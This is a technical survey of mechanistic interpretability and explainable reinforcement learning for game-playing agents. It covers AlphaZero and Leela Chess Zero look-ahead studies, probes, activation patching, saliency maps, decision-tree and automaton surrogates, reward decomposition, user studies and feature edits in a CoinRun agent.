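# Mechanistic interpretability of reinforcement learning agents and game-playing systems

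## How game-playing agents are built and how their networks are examined

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program through reward. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a board game, a maze or a video game, and a training procedure makes actions that lead to reward more likely. In most current systems, the procedure adjusts a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters). Engineers choose the reward and the procedure but not what the network computes between its input and its move, and the trained parameters come with no description of what they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

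Games are convenient for interpretability research. A researcher can list every legal chess move and check a network's choice against a strong engine. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes this as an advantage over language.

### States, rewards and values

Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, gives the standard vocabulary in board-game terms. The position on the board is the state, a move is an action, and the score of the final position is the reward, commonly +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In other environments rewards can arrive at any step. The return from time t adds them up, with later rewards counting for less:

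Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. For chess and Go it is normally 1, so a win in ninety moves is worth as much as a win in twenty. A γ slightly below 1 favours short routes, which suits an agent in a maze. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through the case γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

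The policy, p(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. An agent that sees only part of its environment chooses actions from its observations instead, sometimes with a memory of earlier ones. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent keeps following its policy. If a maze agent takes a 15-step route half the time and a 17-step route otherwise, the value of its starting square is about 0.85. The same square has a lower value for an agent that tends to get lost.

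### Policy gradients and the critic

Policy-gradient training changes the policy directly. The agent plays an episode, and the procedure then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. "Expected" needs a number, and the critic, a second trained function, supplies it by estimating V(s). In a common variant, advantage actor-critic, each step contributes the update

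θ ← θ + η · A · ∇ log p(a|s), with A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for a small step size and s′ for the next state. The term ∇ log p(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more probable. Suppose the critic's estimate for the current state is 0.84, the agent steps left without reward, and the estimate for the new state is 0.86. The advantage A is then 0.99 × 0.86 − 0.84, or about 0.01, so stepping left becomes slightly more likely. The critic learns at the same time by moving its estimate for s towards r + γV(s′), which includes its own estimate for s′.

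The policy and critic often share one network with two output parts, a policy head and a value head. A quantity that researchers find in the shared layers may therefore serve either head or both.

This scheme is model-free because it has no component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. Model-based methods have one. Designers can train it from experience, as in MuZero, or supply the rules of the game.

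### AlphaZero's training loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that is given the rules of the game. Its network takes a position s and returns a vector p, which holds a probability for every move, and an estimate v of the result: (p, v) = f(s). Training starts from random parameters and uses only self-play, games that the system plays against itself.

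Before each move in these games the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that builds a tree of possible continuations. One search consists of 800 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and descends the tree, taking at every step the move m with the highest score. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, writes out the score for KataGo, a Go engine of the same general design:

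score(m) = V(m) + k · P(m) · √N / (1 + N(m))

V(m) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through m. P(m) is the policy head's probability for m, N(m) is the number of visits to m so far, N is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position, and k is a constant (1.1 in KataGo). The second part of the score is a bonus for moves with a high policy probability and few visits. When N is 100, a move with probability 0.5 and 60 visits gets a bonus of 0.09, while a move with probability 0.1 and one visit gets 0.55. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, evaluates it with the network, and includes that value in the averages along the path.

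Promising moves accumulate visits, and each move's share of the visits forms a probability distribution, π. The program draws its move from π, plays on to the end and records the result z. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value head. If v was 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term, a cross-entropy, trains the policy head to match the visit shares. If the search gave 600 of its 800 visits to one move and 200 to another, and the policy head gave each a probability of 0.5, the term is 0.69. It reaches its minimum of 0.56 when the policy head gives 0.75 and 0.25. The third term penalises large parameters, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The updated network guides the next round of searches. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 updates on batches of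 4,096 positions, and self-play produced 44 million games during training.

The policy head thus learns to output in a single pass what the search needed 800 simulations to find. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that the loss indirectly pushes the network to predict the consequences of its moves. This is a reason to test whether the network looks ahead, but it is hardly evidence that it does, because a large enough set of pattern rules might match the search's visit counts nearly as well.

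### Why studies switch the search off

Most interpretability work on these engines examines the network alone. The tree search looks ahead by design, so finding future moves represented in the combined system would not show what the network had learned. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give this reason for studying only the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The version they studied was trained on searches run with an earlier model, which is much the same objective as AlphaZero's. McGrath and colleagues leave out the search because they want to study the "intuitive" side of AlphaZero's play.

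The network is still a strong player without search. Jenner and colleagues measured a Lichess rating above 2600, a level few humans reach, using one forward pass per move. Findings about the network alone may not apply to the full engine, since search can correct the network's mistakes by looking a few moves ahead.

### Three kinds of network

AlphaZero's chess network is a residual convolutional network whose layers consist of channels, each an 8×8 map with one number per square. McGrath and colleagues describe a version with 20 blocks of 256 channels, which gives 16,384 activations (intermediate numbers) at the end of each block. Each block computes a correction to its input, adds it to the input and sets negative results to zero. The filters that compute the correction cover only 3×3 squares, so each one carries information just one square in any direction, and it takes several layers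 to connect squares at opposite ends of a bishop's long diagonal. KataGo spreads information faster by using pooling layers, which feed board-wide averages and maxima of some channels back to every location.

A recurrent convolutional network keeps some of its channels from one time step to the next and combines them with the new observation. Some versions run the same layers several times before each action. The best-known example in this field plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Recurrence lets researchers measure at which pass a quantity appears and whether an artificial change to it persists into later steps.

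The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with one token for each of the 64 squares. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each square has a vector of 768 numbers that every layer updates, so a researcher can intervene on one square at one layer. Together these vectors make up the residual stream. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which copy information between any two squares, in either direction, in proportion to computed weights. At the end, the policy head uses the vectors for a move's start and target squares to compute the move's logit, a raw score that is later converted into a probability. Jenner and colleagues found that a square's vector generally holds information about that square, though nothing guarantees this. Both their study and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*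 (2025) use a copy of the network fine-tuned to take only the current position as input, which makes altered positions simpler to construct.

### Reading a network: probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small predictor trained to recover some chosen quantity from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues fitted linear probes, weighted sums of one layer's activations, to concepts such as king safety, using up to 100,000 positions per concept and testing on positions held out from training. They penalised large weights so that each probe relied on few activations. The simplicity is deliberate, since a powerful probe might do the computing itself. (Where researchers have no list of concepts to start from, dictionary learning can propose directions in activation space instead.)

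A probe's accuracy means little without controls:

- **Raw input.** The same kind of probe reads the encoded board directly. If it does as well, the network's layers have added nothing. A network cannot hold more information about a position than the position itself contains. What it can do is put the information into a form that a simple predictor can use.
- **Untrained network.** Random layers already reshuffle the input in ways that can help a probe. Jenner and colleagues' probe for a future move reached 92% accuracy on Leela and 15% on a randomly initialised copy.
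- **Random labels.** McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on random numbers. Success there would mean that the probe can fit anything.

Passing all three shows that the quantity can be read from the network, but not that the network uses it, or even that the network represents that quantity rather than a correlated one. Failure does not show that the quantity is absent, either. For example, a network might mark a capturable queen on whichever square the queen stands, and a probe restricted to a few squares would miss many cases.

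The logit lens applies the network's own output head to an intermediate layer, so it yields a complete policy at every depth without a new predictor. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted it to Leela and had the resulting policies play each other. Playing strength rose from a rating of 351 at the input to 1,055 after ten of the fifteen layers and 2,268 at the output. Because the lens is equivalent to deleting the contributions of all later layers, it gives only the move the network would play if it stopped there. The later layers may use the same activations quite differently. Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the output.

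### Changing a network: patching, ablation and steering

To find out whether a network uses some piece of information, a researcher has to change that information and see how the output changes. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run of the network into another. Jenner and colleagues record the network's activations on a chess puzzle and on a corrupted copy, which might have one piece added or removed. They then rerun the original puzzle, replacing the activations of one component, such as a single square at layer 10, with those from the corrupted run. They measure how much the log odds of the correct move change. A fall of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%. A large fall means that the component held information the network needed. Patching activations from the original run into the corrupted one tests whether the component is enough to restore the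 correct answer.

What the experiment can detect depends on the corruption used. If the two positions differ in many ways, almost every component will matter. Jenner and colleagues therefore picked small changes that strongly affect Leela but barely affect a weaker network, hoping to bypass shallow rules. Patching shows where the information that matters is located, but identifying that information requires a further experiment.

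Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to an average, and can target as little as one attention weight between two squares. It may understate a component's importance if other components take over the missing function, or overstate it if the altered activations are unlike any that arise in normal operation and so disrupt the network generally. McGrath and colleagues raise this second concern about all interventions on a network's internals. Editing the board position instead is also difficult, because concepts are entangled. For example, when a queen is pinned, shielding its own king from attack, moving it aside to make it safe from capture also puts the king in check.

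Steering adds a vector to the activations, or sets them by hand, to change behaviour in a chosen way. When Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela away from an apparent preference for safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles where an intermediate layer had the correct move but the original output did not. Successful steering shows that a direction in the activations can control behaviour, but not that the network ordinarily relies on it. A large enough push in almost any direction will change behaviour, so random vectors of equal size are a sensible comparison.

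These measurements usually concern a single decision. When an agent moves through an environment, a small change in one action's probability may have no lasting effect, or its effects may compound over time. Researchers can find out which happens with a closed-loop test, in which the altered network acts for a whole episode.

### Heuristics, look-ahead and search

Much of the debate over game-playing networks is about whether they choose good moves by heuristics, look-ahead or search. A heuristic maps features of the current state directly to an action. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a network that plays knight forks, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, based only on how they look on the board. A network uses look-ahead when its representation of future moves or states helps determine the current move. Search also requires considering several possible futures, evaluating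 each, and choosing among them.

To show that a network looks ahead, experimenters must be able to decode future moves from it better than they can from controls, and disturbing the representation of those moves must change the present move. Decoding alone is not enough because present and future moves are correlated. A position that calls for a certain knight sacrifice usually calls for a certain follow-up, so a probe might recover the follow-up from the pattern of the sacrifice. McGrath and colleagues infer from a probe for mating threats that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead. That inference seems premature, because a threat of mate is also a property of the current position, and the probe cannot distinguish a network that recognises the pattern from one that works through the move.

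The choice of test positions also affects what a result shows. Jenner and colleagues discarded every puzzle that a smaller version of Leela could solve, because heuristics might well be enough for those, and kept only the remaining puzzles that the full network solved. Look-ahead in these puzzles would be a real finding about hard positions, but it would not show how the network handles ordinary ones.

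To show that a network searches, an experimenter would have to find that it represents at least two competing continuations from the same position, each with its own evaluation, and then show that lowering the evaluation of the preferred line shifts the choice to the other. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and state that they did not test for this. The claim that a network uses only heuristics is even harder to support. An experimenter can build positions in which a familiar pattern is present but the usual continuation fails. If the network plays the usual move anyway, the pattern probably drives that choice, but the network may still look ahead in other positions.

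## Saliency maps, surrogate policies and what they leave unexplained

Patching, ablation and steering all require access to a network's activations. The neighbouring field of explainable reinforcement learning aims to make an agent's behaviour understandable to people, mostly by working from inputs, outputs and rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. Saulières counts 54 works that train a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque agent. Half of the surrogates are decision trees.

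### Perturbation saliency

A saliency map is a heat map over the input that marks the regions to which a network's output is most sensitive. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make one by blurring the image a little at a time. Their agents receive 80×80 greyscale frames and have a policy head and a value head on a shared recurrent network. The procedure for the current frame I is:

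1. Blur the whole frame to obtain a second image, A.
2. Choose a location (i, j) and mix the two images around it: Φ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask M is close to 1 at (i, j) and falls to almost zero about 15 pixels away, so only that neighbourhood becomes blurred.
3. Run the network on Φ, leaving earlier frames as they were, and compare the policy head's logits u and the value V with the originals: S_policy = ½‖u(I) − u(Φ)‖² and S_value = ½(V(I) − V(Φ))².
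4. Repeat at every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 locations, and plot the scores over the frame.

If a Pong agent's logits for up, down and stay are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the policy saliency at the ball is half the sum of the squared changes, ½(0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.40. If blurring a patch of background only lowers the first logit to 1.9, the saliency there is 0.005. Blurring the ball reduces the probability of moving up from 73% to 48%, but up remains the most likely action. Saliency can therefore be high even when the agent's preferred action stays the same. It can also be high when the policy doesn't change at all, since adding 1 to all three logits gives a saliency of 1.5 but leaves every probability the same.

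The method needs only the network's outputs. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a grey patch would add edges that the network might react to.

They also tested the method on a case with a known answer. They trained agents to imitate an expert on frames with extra "hint pixels" that encoded the expert's most likely action, and trained control agents with random values in the same pixels. The two groups played indistinguishably, but their saliency maps clearly differed. In Ms. Pac-Man, weak agents appeared from the maps to be tracking corridors and ignoring the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that it included no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

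### Changing the game to test a saliency claim

A saliency map measures which pixels the agent's output is sensitive to. An interpretation such as "the agent is aiming at the tunnel" goes beyond that measurement and needs its own test. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

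Atrey and colleagues tested three types of saliency map on agents for Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which an experimenter can move any object. Changing the game state produces a proper frame, whereas blurring produces images that never occur in the game, so the network's response to them may be meaningless. If a map shows that the network has learned a concept, saliency should follow that concept when it moves.

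- **Tunnels in Breakout.** A gap in the brick wall was highly salient, which fits the popular account that agents learn to tunnel through the wall. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways and also mirrored the scene. Saliency did not stay with the gap, and depended heavily on where on the screen the gap was.
- **The score in Amidar.** The displayed score was often as salient as the player. The researchers froze it, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, with 50 samples of 1,000 steps. The rewards changed by different amounts, often because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.
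- **Nearby enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed more salient when they were close. When the researchers moved them nearer or farther away, the correlation between distance and saliency was never stronger than 0.07 in either direction.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but cannot establish explanations. This seems right, though the Amidar map correctly suggested that the score affected how the agent played. It could not show how the network used the score. The Breakout result likewise counts against a general tunnel concept, but is less informative about whether the agent responds to a gap in its usual place.

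### Decision trees fitted to a network

A surrogate policy is a simpler policy that imitates the original. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which fits a decision tree to a trained network. The tree plays the game, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reached, and the algorithm trains a new tree on all the examples so far. Letting the tree play matters because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never have visited.

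VIPER then concentrates on states where a mistake would greatly reduce the return. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the network's policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the expected return from following that policy from the start. VIPER samples each state in proportion to V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a), the expected return lost by taking the worst action. If V(s) is 20 and the worst action has a Q of 19.9, the state has weight 0.1. If the worst action has a Q of 5, the weight is 15, and the state appears 150 times as often in training. For Atari Pong, this produced a tree of 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score of 21. The same imitation procedure without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes.

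Trees are much easier to verify than networks. In a toy version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree of 31 nodes that scored perfectly in simulation, then used a solver to try to prove that it never loses. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillated and could miss. After they added one node to correct the tree's action there, the solver completed the proof. Each verification took about five seconds.

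The original network did not fail on that counterexample. A surrogate may make errors that the network does not, and a proof about the tree does not guarantee anything about the network. The proof is useful if engineers deploy the tree instead of the network.

In Atari Pong, the network and the tree must work differently because the network took images, while the tree took positions and velocities that a separate program had extracted. The tree therefore cannot explain how the network located the ball. Size is another limit. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can trace the rules behind one action of a large VIPER tree but cannot work through the whole tree in their head. Some of that size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve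 the best trade-off between size and performance.

Bastani and colleagues judge their trees mainly by reward. Recent work also reports fidelity, the share of states in which the surrogate and the original choose the same action. *ReShap* (2026) defines it as

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1{π_surrogate(s) = π_original(s)}

where S is the set of test states and the term in braces counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. Agreement in 970 of 1,000 states gives 97%, whichever 30 states are wrong. Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case in which one policy matches the best policy at every step but one and earns nothing, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. Reward can mislead too. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), the decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man outscored the network it was meant to explain. That may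 be welcome in a player, but it means that the tree was not behaving like the network.

### Automata extracted from recurrent agents

A decision tree whose only input is the current state cannot represent memory. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn a recurrent agent into a finite-state machine, a diagram in which each state has an action and arrows show which observations lead from one state to another. They train two small networks, one to compress and reconstruct the agent's memory and the other its observation features, using units that can only be −1, 0 or 1. They insert these networks into the agent and, if its score falls, fine-tune it to match the original action probabilities. Each combination of memory values that occurs during play becomes a state, and each combination of observation values becomes an observation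 symbol. A standard algorithm then merges logically equivalent states.

On synthetic tasks with known answers, this method recovered the correct minimal machine in nearly every case. In Pong it reduced about 370 states to three, and the resulting machine got a perfect score and needed no memory. The machine for Bowling ignored the screen and ran through a fixed sequence of actions. In Breakout the score fell from 773 to between 377 and 423 because the machine did not press the button that restarts play after the first board.

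A finite-state machine extracted from a recurrent policy is closer to the original mechanism than a separately trained tree, because the bottlenecks used to extract it sit inside the agent. But merging the machine's states can hide how the policy works. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the merged machines put visibly different game situations into one state. They then looked in the unmerged machines for decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. They removed the branches one at a time and kept each removal that lowered the score by no more than a set tolerance.

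In all seven Atari games, every decision point could be removed from the surrogate machines without lowering the score, leaving machines that played a fixed sequence of actions. In one Pong agent, the only decision point had separated odd from even rounds, using a tiny difference in the ball's starting position that did not affect the result. A saliency map would highlight the ball here, wrongly suggesting that this difference mattered to the result. Two machines derived from the Pong agent both score 21, although one reacts to observations and the other ignores them, so the score alone cannot show which one describes the network.

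These were deterministic versions of the games, where a fixed sequence of actions can win. In Lunar Lander, which has random variation, pruning left 184 of 195 decision points in one machine and 230 of 249 in another. With randomised Atari games, Danesh and colleagues often got machines too large and fragmented to analyse.

### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition explains a choice by the kinds of reward the agent expects from it. The designer splits the reward into named parts, such as pills eaten, ghosts eaten and dying, and trains a separate estimate Q_c(s,a) for each part c. The agent takes the action with the largest sum, Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a). Suppose the estimates for going left are 4 for pills, 1 for ghosts and −2 for dying, and those for going right are 2, 6 and −6. The agent goes left, because the sum is 3 for left and 2 for right. Subtracting the estimates for right from those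 for left gives +2, −5 and +4, so the agent expects less reward from ghosts on the left, but more from pills and a smaller penalty for dying. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this list of differences a reward difference explanation.

The sum of the displayed numbers determines the agent's action, so there is no surrogate and no gap in fidelity. However, the agent must be trained with a decomposed reward from the start. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found no loss of performance in a driving task. A game like chess, with a single result at the end, has much less reward to split.

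The numbers are predictions, and their errors can be informative. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, noticed that their strategy-game agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging allies even when it attacked enemies, because random exploratory moves had hit allies during training. The decomposition revealed the odd prediction but not how the network computed it. An agent could produce the same estimates from memorised patterns or from a representation of future states.

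### Whether explanations help people

The results of user studies depend a good deal on what participants are asked. In the hint-pixel experiment, Greydanus and colleagues asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. The control agent was chosen by 35.5% with video alone and by 58.1% with saliency maps.

Anderson and colleagues gave 124 people without AI training saliency maps, decomposed rewards, both or neither. Those who saw both described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. But nobody got better at predicting its next move over 14 decisions, and on three of those decisions the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. Some participants complained that there was too much to take in.

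Septon and colleagues asked 127 people to rank the priorities of a driving agent and 159 to rank those of Pac-Man agents. Reward decomposition helped in both studies. The researchers acknowledge that the task suits the method unusually well, because its bar charts come close to displaying the answer.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on four different rewards: for eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. A hundred participants then tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

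| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting from a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. The reward forecast worked well mainly for the agent that was trying to die, which was the only one with negative rewards. The best explanation was more footage of the agent's behaviour. Participants were often overconfident, and their self-rated understanding of an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

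Explanations in words have done better on a narrower task, helping people predict an agent's next action. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted significantly more accurately after reading a language model's explanation, with no significant difference between these explanations and expert-written ones. However, *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and that testing people on the next action rules out any explanation that mentions it.

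*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) replaces the human judge with a language model. From each explanation, the model derives five predictions about what the agent would do if the state changed in a particular way, and the benchmark checks them against the agent. This turns Atrey and colleagues' demand for falsifiable claims into a routine measurement. But because each explanation generates its own tests, equal scores may reflect tests of unequal difficulty.

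There is less evidence that explanations help people correct an agent. Participants in the studies by Greydanus, Anderson, Septon, Towers and their colleagues judged agents, described them or predicted their behaviour, but did not repair them. VIPER's designers made the repairs to the toy Pong controller themselves.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Except for the automata, these methods don't show how the network computes its output from its input. The hint-pixel agents show why that matters. A tree fitted to one of these agents using the ball and paddle positions might agree with it in almost every state, because the hints encode an expert's response to those positions. The tree's rules would describe how to hit the ball, but the network would be reading the expert's response from the top of the screen. If the hints were removed, the network would probably stop playing well even though the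 tree still could. Saliency maps can reveal this difference because the hints occupy different pixels from the ball and paddle. They lose this advantage when two mechanisms use the same pixels, as a chess heuristic and a look-ahead computation would.

Separating those requires an intervention on the intermediate computation, such as activation patching. Internal analysis can also find information that never reaches the output. Sandmann and colleagues, for example, found correct moves in Leela's middle layers that were not its final choice. But internal analysis needs the weights and a lot of labour, and it usually covers one network and one type of decision. A saliency map takes only a few hundred forward passes, and a surrogate can be fitted to a black-box agent. No mechanistic account of a game-playing network discussed so far comes with a proof like the one for the 31-node tree.

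## What the visual layers of Atari and Procgen agents detect

An agent that receives only pixels has to work out where the ball, the enemy or the exit is. Its convolutional layers start this process, and researchers can examine their channels one at a time. Most of the evidence comes from two collections of games, Atari and Procgen. Atari agents usually receive the last four frames as 84×84 greyscale images. Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, generates its levels at random and gives the agent 64×64 colour images.

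### Finding what excites a unit

Feature visualisation looks for inputs that strongly activate a chosen unit or channel. One version builds the input. It starts from random noise and repeatedly applies

x ← x + η∇a(x)

where x is the image, a(x) the unit's activation and η a small step size. The other version searches frames from actual play for the patches with the highest activation.

Building an input that strongly activates a unit could in principle separate what the unit responds to from what merely appears alongside it. If a unit responds to yellow, the top patches from a game might all show coins, while the built image would just be yellow. But the optimisation can also produce images unlike anything the game can display, and in agents trained on one narrow game it usually does. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied the method to an agent for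 CoinRun, a platform game. Beyond the first layer they got featureless clouds of colour, although the same method works well on image classifiers. They tried more jitter between steps, penalties on extreme colours, other objectives, and retraining the agent with randomly generated sprites or added noise, but none of these helped. Their explanation is that a game with few sprites needs little visual ability, so the network can pick out objects by small configurations of pixels. Detectors of this kind work on the game's own frames but respond unpredictably to other images.

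Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the search closer to real frames by training a generative model of the game's states and optimising that model's compressed code instead of raw pixels. The resulting images depend on the generative model as well as the agent. Patches from actual play don't depend on a generative model, but they show only the inputs that produce a feature's most extreme responses. For example, every top patch for one CoinRun feature contains a buzzsaw, but the feature often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

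### The Atari Zoo

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) released agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 games, all with three convolutional layers of the same design. Five of the algorithms follow gradients. The other two are evolutionary, which means they try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well.

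First-layer weights connect directly to pixels, so researchers can display them as small images. In gradient-trained agents, these filters sometimes resemble edge detectors, though they are less crisp than those in image classifiers, and they weight the current frame more heavily than earlier ones. Filters in evolved agents are less regular and don't weight the current frame more heavily. In Seaquest, the policy-gradient method A2C and the evolutionary methods converged on the same mediocre strategy despite these differences in their filters.

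Such and colleagues noticed a third-layer unit that responded to submarines in a Seaquest agent trained by Ape-X, a method that estimates the return from each action. They confirmed this by searching for the image patches that activated the unit most. They found no similarly specialised unit in the evolved agents. They did not ablate the unit, so the result doesn't show whether the agent relies on it.

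Building inputs produced recognisable images for some agents but not others. For Rainbow, another value-based method, an image optimised for one Seaquest output contained a submarine and the seabed, and one optimised for a hidden unit in Freeway seemed to contain traffic lanes. Images optimised for the Seaquest outputs of DQN, an older relative of Rainbow, contained nothing recognisable. It is hard to tell why, because the two agents differ in more than one way. Rainbow outputs probabilities of different returns while DQN outputs single estimates, and Rainbow also tends to play better.

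### Objects in the CoinRun agent

Hilton and colleagues did the most complete analysis of a pixel-based agent's visual features. They studied an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The network takes a single 64×64 image as input and has no memory, so the game draws the agent's velocity in the top left corner as two grey squares. Training lasted about 2 billion time steps. The only reward is for the coin, so the value head in effect estimates the chance of completing the level, slightly discounted for delay.

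The researchers used five convolutional layers instead of the twelve in their starting design, which concentrated the recognisable features in the 32-channel third layer. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) goes further by building an interpretable feature extractor into a Rainbow agent.

1. Measure how much each activation in the third layer contributes to the value estimate. Write the value as V = F(A), where A is the layer's activations and F is the rest of the network. The contributions are A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα, a method called integrated gradients. The integral averages the slope of F as the activations grow from zero to their actual size. If there were one activation of 3 and F were its square, the slope at 3 would be 6, and 6 × 3 = 18 would overstate the true rise of 9. The average slope is 3, which gives the right answer.
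2. Collect the contributions from a few thousand frames in a matrix M, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. Positive and negative contributions go into separate rows, because the next step needs non-negative numbers.
3. Factorise M ≈ WH, where no entry of W or H is negative. Each row of H is a feature, meaning a weighted combination of channels, and W gives its strength at each position. In practice each feature was close to a single channel, so this step mostly selected the channels that mattered.
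4. Label each feature by looking at the patches that activate it most.

The labels included coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and a mixed feature for the agent or an enemy moving right. When the contributions were displayed over a video of the agent playing, they usually had the expected sign, with coins raising the value and enemies lowering it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlated objects explain the exceptions. Suppose the value should rise by 2% when the end of the level appears, and the end always has both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result.

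The agent failed about one level in 200, and the display usually showed why. Once, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent steered towards the buzzsaw because its network had no memory. The researchers also looked for sudden errors in the value estimate. In one case, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent activated the buzzsaw feature.

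### Making the agent blind to an obstacle

Labels and selected examples can mislead, so Hilton and colleagues tested two of the features by editing the weights. If v is a feature's direction in the 32-dimensional channel space, the matrix P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes the component of an activation vector along v. They multiplied the next layer's weights by P, which stops that layer from receiving the feature at any position. Each edited agent then played 10,000 levels in a closed-loop test. The table shows the share of levels lost to each cause.

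| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The buzzsaw edit increased deaths by buzzsaw 34-fold and made nothing else worse. The enemy edit was less specific, since deaths from right-moving enemies rose eightfold, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

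The agent also detects buzzsaws in some way that the researchers did not identify. When they made buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. Removing the feature therefore produced only about 39% of the possible increase in losses to buzzsaws, and repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered.

These edits deliberately made the agent worse, and choosing them took a lot of manual analysis. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) automates the choice for a different kind of agent, one that learns a model of its environment, and reports that 90% of edits succeed on average.

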